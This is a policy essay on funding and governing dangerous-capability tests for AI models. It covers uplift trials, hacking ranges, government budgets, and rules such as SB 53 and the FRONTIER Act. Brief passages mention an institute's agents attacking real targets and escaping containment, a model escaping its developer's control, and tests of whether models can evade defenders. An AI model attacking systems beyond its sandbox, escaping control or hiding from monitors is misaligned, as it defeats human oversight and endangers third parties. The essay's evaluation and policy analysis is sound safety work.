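|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million |
| Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices | $1.9 million |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million |
| 40 unpublished software flaws | $2–4 million |
| A laboratory trial with 640 novices | $8 million |
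| CAISI's budget for one year | $10 million |

The first three figures come from the METR post on uplift trials. The $8 million is a rough estimate for a trial large enough to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the novices' success rate. It assumes that costs rise in proportion to the number of participants, though they might rise more slowly because some design work doesn't depend on the trial's size. Even so, one such trial could use up most of CAISI's funding for a year.

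The estimate for software flaws uses a price of $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, which EquiStamp's head gave Axios. The company had received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws.

Buying software flaws for a test has another drawback besides the price. If the testers report a flaw, the software's maker will fix it and the test may soon be out of date. If they keep it secret, everyone who uses the software remains exposed to anyone else who finds or buys the same flaw. A government that paid for such a secret test would be leaving its own citizens' computers vulnerable. Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids this problem because it needs no purchased flaws.

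Axios also reports that bigger hacking tests are becoming prohibitively expensive because they use so much computing, but this isn't true of all of them. A full attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so ten attempts would cost $850. For a test like that, the larger expense is probably paying skilled people to build it and to replace it when models get too good.

### Four ways to get a test built

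Thurnherr and colleagues describe four routes. The examples in the last column are from the tests and trials described earlier, and some fit only loosely:

| Route | Main advantages | Main disadvantages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute builds the test | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to develop other testers | AISI's attack exercise on a copy of its own research platform |
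| The institute works with contractors | Specialist skills with close oversight | Expensive; takes coordination | RAND's hacking trial for AISI |
| A funder gives grants to outside groups | Flexibility; several groups can check one another's work | Less control over quality, less public accountability | LAB-Bench and Cybench |
| A developer builds the test | Expertise and low cost | Conflict of interest, weak oversight | OpenAI's BioBasicsBench |

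They choose between the routes in two steps. The first is to work out who can build the test, which depends on the skills and model access it requires, how sensitive the information is, and how much it will cost. Tests for misuse of open-weight models require more access than most because the testers need to try retraining the model.

The second step is to decide which of the capable organisations should build each missing test. If a danger is close and no adequate test exists, speed matters most. The more severe the danger, the more the builder's independence matters. A builder with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could quickly tell whether the test was any good.

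#### A biological gap

Nobody has published a laboratory trial large enough to show whether current models moderately improve a novice's chances of success. Running one takes specialist knowledge and a laboratory, but little or no classified information. The organisers don't need access to the model's internals, but they do need a version with its safety filters off, which the Active Site trial had. Universities, nonprofits, AISI and the developers could all run one if they had the money. The severity of the danger is a reason not to leave it to developers.

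For a similar case, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify. That seems right, but they expected such studies to be fairly cheap because the work involves no long technical process. This may be true of a study in which people write plans, but Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. A funder who budgeted for a cheap study would get another trial that was too small.

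They argue that a government institute should instead build one test in-house. In this test, experts with almost complete access to a model try to get it to produce detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The experts may need classified information to design the test, and its results would themselves be dangerous.

#### A hacking gap

Current hacking tests provide little evidence about whether a model can avoid defenders who are looking for it. People inside and outside government have the skills to build a defended network for such tests, and most of the information they need isn't secret. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend grants to outside groups here too, based on their own hacking example, which requires only ordinary access to a model.

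A defended network is more demanding than that example because people have to staff the defence, which adds to the cost of each run. Intelligence agencies may also know more than a grant recipient about how skilled intruders hide. But the results are easy to check, since a captured flag proves that the model broke in and the defenders' records show when they noticed. A joint contract therefore looks better than a grant. A security company could build the network and run its defences, while AISI and the NCSC contributed what they know about real attackers. AISI says it is building ranges with active monitoring, so public money is already going into this gap.

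Whoever gets the contract would also need money for containment. AISI had a security team to notice when its agents attacked real targets last July, but a small company or university group may have no one monitoring its tests.

### What governments spend

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, gets, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November. That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI, although it also does work other than building tests for dangerous capabilities, such as investigating why models misbehave.

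America's spending for 2027 is still undecided. The proposals for CAISI differ by a factor of five:

| Proposal | Money for CAISI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | A request to Congress |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved by committee in June |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

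The White House request is surprisingly generous to CAISI, given that it would cut the budget of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, by more than half. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, reports that NIST's budget would fall from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, while its spending on AI would rise from $56 million to $73 million. Most of the new AI money would go to CAISI, including $11 million to evaluate American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would pay for research, published evaluations of leading models, and promoting AI "that protects free speech and American values". NIST would get 34 more staff positions for its AI work.

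Passing the House bill wouldn't by itself give CAISI any money, because the bill only authorises what Congress may later provide. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a unanimous committee vote for the bill and wide agreement that $20 million was too little. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he then withdrew. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, somebody will have to introduce it again.

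In April, members of the House had asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. Their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), put the 2026 total for that work at $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own spending bill on 12 November. The summary, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for CAISI. The NIST figure is well above the White House request and close to what NIST received in 2026, excluding one-off projects.

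None of these 2027 amounts is law. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026), a 19 November analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, notes that temporary funding runs out on 11 December and that negotiations continue.

### What foundations and companies pay for

Foundations can move faster than government. In a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered between $200,000 and $5 million per project and aimed to answer initial enquiries within two weeks. The White House sent Congress its funding request for CAISI in April 2026, and eight months later the centre still doesn't know how much money it will get.

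Governments have already relied on tests that philanthropy paid for. An earlier Open Philanthropy funding call, from November 2023, supported benchmarks, including LAB-Bench and Cybench, that British and American government testers used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. Both benchmarks are now largely too easy for leading models. Benchmarks therefore need repeated funding, and a foundation may lose interest before the third or fourth replacement.

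Foundations also choose which dangers to fund tests for. The 2025 call accepted only tests of agents, and it singled out AI research, adapting to hostile environments, undermining human oversight and hacking. Applicants could propose tests for other dangers if they explained how the ability would lead to a catastrophe, but biological and chemical weapons weren't on the main list. Open Philanthropy had good reasons for its priorities, and it wanted tests hard enough to provide rule-in evidence. Still, if a few grant-makers all prefer tests of agents, nobody may pay for a hard set of practical chemistry questions.

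Companies pay for the tests they need for their own products. Axios reported that Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. Companies have no obligation to share such tests.

When a developer has access to someone else's test, outsiders may find the developer's scores harder to trust. Leading models scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, at its release, and OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%. Open Philanthropy pointed out that OpenAI had run the test itself, had used much more computing power and had access to the benchmark. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model on the questions, but an evaluator who wants a clean comparison would prefer to be able to rule that out.

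### Whether developers should pay instead

Taxpayers could reasonably object to paying to test products that make other people rich. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that there is a case for AI companies to bear most of the cost, since they have the most to gain. Companies could fund the tests without controlling them by paying fees to a public body, which would choose the testers and the tests.

That is a strong objection to using taxes for routine tests of individual models. Requiring developers to do the testing would also make them pay for it, but it would leave them in charge of tests on which they want their models to score low.

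Fees are less suited to research that isn't about any one company's model. Active Site's trial measured how often novices succeed using only the internet. Every developer can use that result, and no particular release made the trial necessary. Collecting fees from foreign developers of open-weight models would also be difficult, because people can download a model without its developer doing any business in their country. Fees also require a law, which takes time to pass. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could cover some of the early costs for two to four years, while more testers establish themselves, and then concentrate on oversight. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the subsidy does end.

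### Evaluators and campaigners with the same funders

Leicht raises the political objection that many prominent testing organisations share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for more testing. In effect, the campaigners are asking governments to support their sister organisations. Opponents of regulation can easily point this out, however good the tests are.

His example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved with Gray Swan, the company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, while helping to draft SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law. Leicht says the conflict was eventually resolved, but had arguably reduced political support a lot by then. The problem extends to the research on who should get the money. The memo on the four routes has fifteen authors, including people from Apollo Research and SecureBio, which build tests, and from AISI, which could receive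 or hand out public funds for them.

Shared funding can influence which tests get built, though it doesn't make a result wrong, and readers can check a published test on its merits. Leicht argues that evaluators are under pressure to produce dramatic findings, because a model that does something alarming 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does it 50% of the time. Developers may welcome these findings too, since a frightening result also advertises a powerful model.

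Leicht proposes that testers become ordinary businesses with no campaign to support, and that governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide which tests to buy. This is partly an argument for public money, because tests of rare disasters have few other customers. The plan would work only if the officials who award the contracts are independent of the testers, which will be hard to arrange in a small field where people often move between the two jobs.

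He also doubts that more tests are always better. If developers keep releasing models after alarming results and nothing bad happens, people learn to ignore the results. A public funder could reduce this risk by asking, before paying for a test, what decision would change if a model passed it. OpenAI has no threshold of concern for its simulated laboratory projects, so a funder would have trouble naming such a decision for them.

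### Tests that become training targets

A public benchmark may speed up the development of the ability it measures, because developers like having a score to improve. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. A government that paid for a very good public test of dangerous abilities might therefore help produce those abilities.

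How serious this is depends on the subject. Companies already want models that find software flaws, because customers will pay for them, so one more hacking benchmark probably makes little difference. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to improve a model's score on a weapons test. Tests of general scientific skill fall in between and are harder to judge, because that skill would be useful in medicine and possibly also in a weapons programme.

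Open Philanthropy wanted benchmark builders to keep a representative set of questions private and compare scores on the public and private questions, which can reveal whether a model has learned the published answers. A funder could go further and publish only the results and the method, but this would make outside scrutiny harder.

### Government testers that lose independence or stop publishing

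The hardest objection to answer concerns CAISI itself. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. A new director had lost the job within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

The White House has become more involved in CAISI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. ABC News carried an account of informal reporting to the White House, but it relies on two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that findings could be altered or softened to please the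 technology industry.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. Some people think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Its parent agency, NIST, has not been completely silent, since it published draft guidance on uplift trials on 24 November. But general guidance does not replace results on named models, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

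The episode weakens the case for simply giving CAISI more money. An institute that keeps its test results private can still warn ministers or press a developer to fix something, but it doesn't provide the shared benefit that is the main reason for taxpayers to fund it. America's road safety agency, by contrast, publishes its crash-test data. Britain's AISI is part of a government department too, so it could face political pressure, but it has published an account of its own failure to contain its agents.

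Congress could require publication as a condition of funding, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker. It could also divide the money among several groups. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute can become a "single point of failure" if its budget is cut, and it can also become one if it stops publishing. University and nonprofit groups with grants could continue testing, but they would still need developers to give them access. A government could inexpensively negotiate that access for them, so that they don't have to rely on a company's goodwill.

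### Where public money would help most

The case for public funding is strongest for large laboratory trials. Hardly any private buyer wants one, developers have too little time to run one before a release, and the results, especially the internet-only baseline, stay useful to everyone. Running a trial of Active Site's size twice a year, as the METR post suggests, would cost about $3.8 million. CAISI can't easily afford that now, but it is less than a quarter of the budget increase the White House has requested. Trials of that size would be too small to detect a modest effect, so one larger trial might be a better use of the money. The case for funding trials with experts is similar, though researchers would first have to agree on what counts as success.

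If a practical chemistry test with specialists' scores cost about as much as the Virology Capabilities Test, a single foundation could pay for it. The lack of a public one may therefore be due less to money than to a shortage of willing specialists or fear of publishing something dangerous. A government could help with both by employing the specialists and keeping the sensitive questions secure. The same approach makes sense for nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But the public would see little of the results, so the justification for funding nuclear tests is national security rather than shared knowledge.

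The case for public money is weakest for ordinary hacking benchmarks. Irregular, Cisco and others already build these because they or their customers need them, and models soon become too capable for the benchmarks to be useful. Public money would be more useful for hacking tests in which defenders respond over days or weeks, especially if the government can contribute knowledge of real attackers that companies don't have. Companies that sell defensive software would also benefit from learning how well it works against AI, so a government could ask them to share the cost of these tests.

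## What developers should have to do while tests are immature

Good tests for some dangers may be years away, but developers keep releasing stronger models. Lawmakers and companies therefore have to decide what developers owe the public while nobody can measure those dangers well.

### What developers owe now

Most of the legal duties apply because of a developer's size or the computing it used to train a model, whatever the model scores on a test:

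| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Do its main duties depend on a test score? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Voluntary in origin, but California makes large developers publish one and follow it | Usually |
| EU AI Act | In force | No |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, but signing is voluntary | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
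| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, but developers take part voluntarily | Yes, on a classified hacking benchmark |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | No |

Test scores matter most in the frameworks developers write for themselves, and state law has begun to make the promises in those frameworks binding. SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework and comply with it. New York takes the same approach, and the bill text published by the State Senate requires developers to explain how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. But developers still choose the thresholds, so they can limit their obligations by promising less.

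According to the copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a large developer that releases a model in California must publish its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The law encourages developers to follow best practice in these disclosures but doesn't require it. A developer could therefore comply by running one weak test, finding nothing, and accurately reporting both the result and the lack of outside involvement.

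New York gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories define tiers of risk, partly by what a model can do, and use them to decide whether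 to go ahead. Unlike SB 53, the code also requires a safety margin for errors in their assessments, including any failure to bring out the model's full ability.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the only American federal scheme that uses a score. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not let officials require a licence, and it does not set up an equivalent benchmark for biological or chemical weapons.

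The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join or the criteria are too narrow. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets secret criteria. The firm also thinks companies that stay out may face informal pressure as others join.

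The government has gone beyond voluntary access. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports a view that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell what test result might lead to another withdrawal.

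The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would set national rules. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported an August push for a September committee session and, after the Hugging Face breach, for new wording on containing models. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Like the CAISI bill, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends. As introduced in July, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this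 clause targets.

### Two decisions about biological weapons

People who disagree about what developers should owe can test their views on two decisions that Anthropic made.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025. Its *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help amateurs. In Anthropic's trial of written plans, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as the group with only the internet, which was half the ratio Anthropic had set as its threshold for concern. The protections included tighter security for the model's weights and filters aimed at a narrow range of weapons questions, so they had very little effect on most users. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional.

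In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Several Anthropic models had already crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

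Anthropic had already expressed doubt about earlier models in the series, calling its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it again reported some uncertainty and kept the same biological safeguards on the related public model, Fable 5.1.

An outside review of the public evidence on that model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that it probably fell short of CB-2 but found the evidence thin. The verdict depended mostly on the judgments of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. One automated test of biological design limited the model to a million tokens, which cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people it was compared with had 2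 to 10 times the resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They also criticized Anthropic for not having outsiders check its conclusion. Anthropic may have fixed some of these problems for Mythos 5.2, but a CB-2 verdict made only a couple of months earlier depended on this evidence.

The threshold has changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than helping a moderately resourced team, so a model might cross the threshold as first written and not as reworded.

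### Letting scores trigger duties

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argued that developers' duties should depend on what their models can do. Under his proposal, if a model can do something dangerous, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay until they are. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. Developers also avoid paying for protections against abilities that their models don't have.

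This approach works only if the score measures what the rule is meant to target. If a rule had required protections only at a fivefold improvement, Claude Opus 4 would have needed none. A rule triggered by high scores on saturated question sets would instead apply to almost every new leading model, whether or not it was dangerous. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2, judged against a threshold the company wrote itself, means no additional duty. But that verdict probably rested on scores and on expert judgment, which a regulator would find hard to verify.

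Righetti proposes starting with the costly decision and working backwards to a test that would justify it. He imagines a large randomised trial in which people without expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, perhaps three months and access to a secure but basic laboratory, and would have to organise the whole project. He thinks sceptics and worried experts might both accept a clear success as a reason for very expensive precautions.

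He admits that they would still have to decide what counts as success, and asks whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough, or 50%. Active Site's easier trial suggests that a success rate alone isn't enough to judge by, because people without AI finished about as often as those with it. A useful trigger would have to specify how much more often people with AI must succeed, and how certain that difference must be.

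Even a convincing trial would be too slow to control individual releases. Developers and governments could instead agree that a pass would trigger duties for every model at least as capable as the one in the trial, and use benchmarks to compare the models.

### Adding safeguards when tests cannot rule danger out

Anthropic's 2025 decision is a clear example of treating doubt as a reason to act. A developer can remove an unnecessary filter later, but it can't undo an attack that its model made possible. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* is much stricter, calling for developers to state the assumptions behind their tests and to halt development if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if they can't justify those assumptions.

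Anthropic seems to have been right to act on doubt with Claude Opus 4. The trial showed a substantial improvement in written plans, nobody knew how much of it would carry over to a laboratory, and the filters were narrow. Later evidence suggests the danger from novices is smaller than many people feared, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence in May 2025.

Mythos 5.2 is a harder case. If Anthropic had to add protections whenever it couldn't clearly rule out CB-2, it might have had to do so by now, given its doubts about the previous models. But its policy has moved away from that standard. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The change is understandable when models score near the maximum on so many tests,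 but it means doubt alone no longer leads to extra protection, as it did for Claude Opus 4.

A developer may never be able to rule a danger out. Ruling out even a low success rate on a single task can take hundreds of failed attempts, and a weapons project involves many tasks. If any remaining doubt were enough to require safeguards, every capable model would need every available safeguard forever. A workable rule would have to specify how much doubt justifies each safeguard.

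### Waiting for valid tests

The scientific case for waiting draws on *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed research on whether language models and biological design tools increase the risk of biological attacks. It found many of the studies speculative, methodologically immature or not very transparent, and concluded that the evidence did not suggest an immediate risk. It called for a sound account of how AI would increase the danger and a rigorous way to test it. This weakens the case for expensive duties, but it doesn't mean that all duties should wait.

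Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a democratic government should be able to justify restrictions to people who reasonably disagree, and that guesses about the probability of catastrophe can't provide that justification. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of beliefs about the danger. Safeguards also harm some people, such as biologists whose legitimate questions get blocked.

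On this view, Anthropic was free to protect Claude Opus 4, but a government would have had little basis for forcing it to. The laboratory trial that gave novices access to that model offers this position some support, though it was too small to rule out that the model helped them. The case for waiting is even stronger with Mythos 5.2. Nobody has a validated test of whether a model can help develop a novel weapon, and the opinions of a handful of experts are a weak basis for forcing a developer to act.

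Waiting for trial results is risky because models can improve faster than researchers can test them. RAND's hacking trial was out of date before RAND published it, so a government that had waited for it would have received reassuring results about obsolete models. Waiting is safer in biology, where physical work still slows people down, but it isn't clear how long that will last.

### Duties that apply whatever the score

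Developers can fulfil some duties without agreement on whether a model is dangerous, such as reporting what they tested, disclosing serious incidents and letting outsiders inspect their evidence. Nat Purser, director of US policy at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but still wanted some changes.

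The bill is a detailed version of this idea. As introduced, it would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risk assessments. Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time.

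*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm. So if a model escaped its developer's control, a regulator could hear about it before anyone got hurt.

Disclosure could have shown outsiders how Anthropic graded Claude Opus 4's weapons plans and chose its threshold, but it wouldn't have blocked any dangerous answers. It could achieve more for Mythos 5.2, because the main complaint about the preceding model was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the biological evidence. California's law would let the company disclose that no outsider took part, but the FRONTIER Act would require a verifier if Anthropic met the revenue and spending limits.

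The verifier would have to assess whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No current test can measure those benefits or that risk. The verifier could still check whether a developer had hidden a result, used a small token budget or broken its own rules, but certifying that a model was safe would be much harder.

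### Who has to prove what

When a test can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, what the developer has to do depends largely on who has the burden of proof. A developer that must show safety before release has to add safeguards or delay, but it has no new duty if the government must show danger before it can act.

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to satisfy an auditor, and the largest would face continuous assessment. But the commerce secretary would have to justify suspending a model. A provisional order would need a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, with the burden of proof still on the secretary, and then go to court.

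That division makes sense because some duties cost far more than others. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm on average. Filters that cost $20 million and prevent half of that harm are worth having if the model has more than a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. Withholding the model prevents all the harm but costs $5 billion, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%.

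We can compare these limits with the invented tests described earlier, which started from a 20% chance of danger. Failing the easy test lowered that chance to about 2%, which is still high enough to justify the filters. Passing it raised the chance to 32%, which is too low to justify withholding the model, but passing the harder test raised it to 88%, which is high enough. Very weak evidence is therefore enough to justify the filters, while withholding the model requires the kind of test Righetti wants.

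The conclusion depends heavily on the amount of harm, which tests don't measure. If a dangerous model would cause $1 trillion in harm, withholding a model would be worthwhile even if the probability that it is dangerous were only 0.5%. People who agree about a test result may therefore disagree about the burden of proof because they have different views of how bad the worst outcome could be.

### The incentive to keep tests weak

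Under almost any rule that uses scores, a developer has reasons to want low ones, and weak elicitation can produce them. The rules differ in how they treat a missing test:

- If only a high score triggers duties, a developer that doesn't build a test never gets a high score.
- If duties wait for valid tests, a developer can delay them by leaving the tests immature.
- If safeguards apply until a developer rules danger out, a missing test costs it money. It has a reason to build one, though it would still prefer one that its model fails.
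- If disclosure applies whatever the score, a developer gains less from a low score but may publish reports too vague to be useful.

The review of Mythos 5.1 found no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May. A valid test is difficult to build, and Anthropic also used experts, so this doesn't show that the company wanted weak tests. But a rule that penalized developers for missing evidence would give it a stronger reason to provide it.

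Outside checks can reduce the incentive to test badly, but verifiers would have the same conflict of interest as other testers who need repeat business. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. It would also prohibit material misrepresentations in verifiers' reports. Neither measure would remove the conflict, because developers would still choose and hire their own verifiers.

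### Alarming results that change nothing

Leicht warned that people learn to ignore alarming results. He wrote this around the time of OpenAI's o1, when no jurisdiction required a model to pass a particular test before release. None of the rules in the table requires every model to pass a particular test either.

He argues that evaluators face a dilemma. If an alarming result means a model is seriously dangerous today, they should openly oppose its release. If it is only a sign of where the technology is heading, dramatic publicity makes people less likely to believe a later warning about a real danger. Opponents of regulation can also point to each model that caused no disaster after a worrying test, even if safeguards or luck prevented one.

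He adds that people can interpret the same result in opposite ways. Those who already fear a capability treat a successful attack in a test as confirmation, while sceptics object that the evaluators asked the model to attack. This makes it hard to agree on a threshold once the result is known.

Leicht wants test results to lead to a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release. It should also be clear whether a result concerns the present model or future ones. Evaluators needn't make the recommendation themselves, since a neutral body could combine their findings. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 came close to what Leicht wants, because outsiders could see that doubt had led to specific protections. The recent CB-2 verdicts are less clear, because they show that Anthropic has become less certain but not what further result would change its decision.

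An alarming score could lead to a larger trial, an outside review or tighter access for the riskiest uses, though not every such score should stop a release. These responses would show people that a warning has consequences even when the evidence is too weak for drastic action.

### Different duties for different dangers

Hacking has repeatable tests, while nuclear weapons have almost no public ones. The same proposals would therefore work very differently for the two dangers:

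| Proposal | Hacking | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's if-then commitments | Evaluators can check many of the abilities that would trigger protections | Developers can write a threshold, but the public has little way to tell when a model reaches it |
| Barnett and Thiergart's duty to justify assumptions | Developers can point to repeated tests, but still have to defend what those tests leave out | Development might have to stop unless private evidence fills the gap |
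| The White House's classified benchmark | A high score can lead to early government access | The order has nothing equivalent |
| The FRONTIER Act's reports and audits | They apply, and auditors have many results to examine | They apply, but auditors have little to examine |

The White House's choice of hacking for its benchmark is sensible, because evaluators can run the same tasks on every model and early access gives defenders time to fix their systems. Requiring early access is useful even if a model's score is somewhat wrong. But a threshold score would need a fixed computing budget, because the same model can score much higher with a larger one. The NSA would also have to replace its tasks as models learn to solve nearly all of them, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

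The danger of novel biological weapons falls somewhere in between. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want Anthropic to use more experts, show how its automated scores change with more computing power, and develop new tests with outside groups. At a minimum, they want an independent assessor to see all the private data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish conclusions. SecureBio has already done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports. A developer could meet this minimum before anyone has built a reliable benchmark.

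Where there are almost no tests, the EU Code's safety margin is a less drastic option than Barnett and Thiergart's halt. A developer would have to be more cautious when evidence is weak, but it could respond with protections matched to the danger. The Code leaves much of that judgment to the developer, so the margin will achieve little unless regulators are willing to challenge one that is too small.
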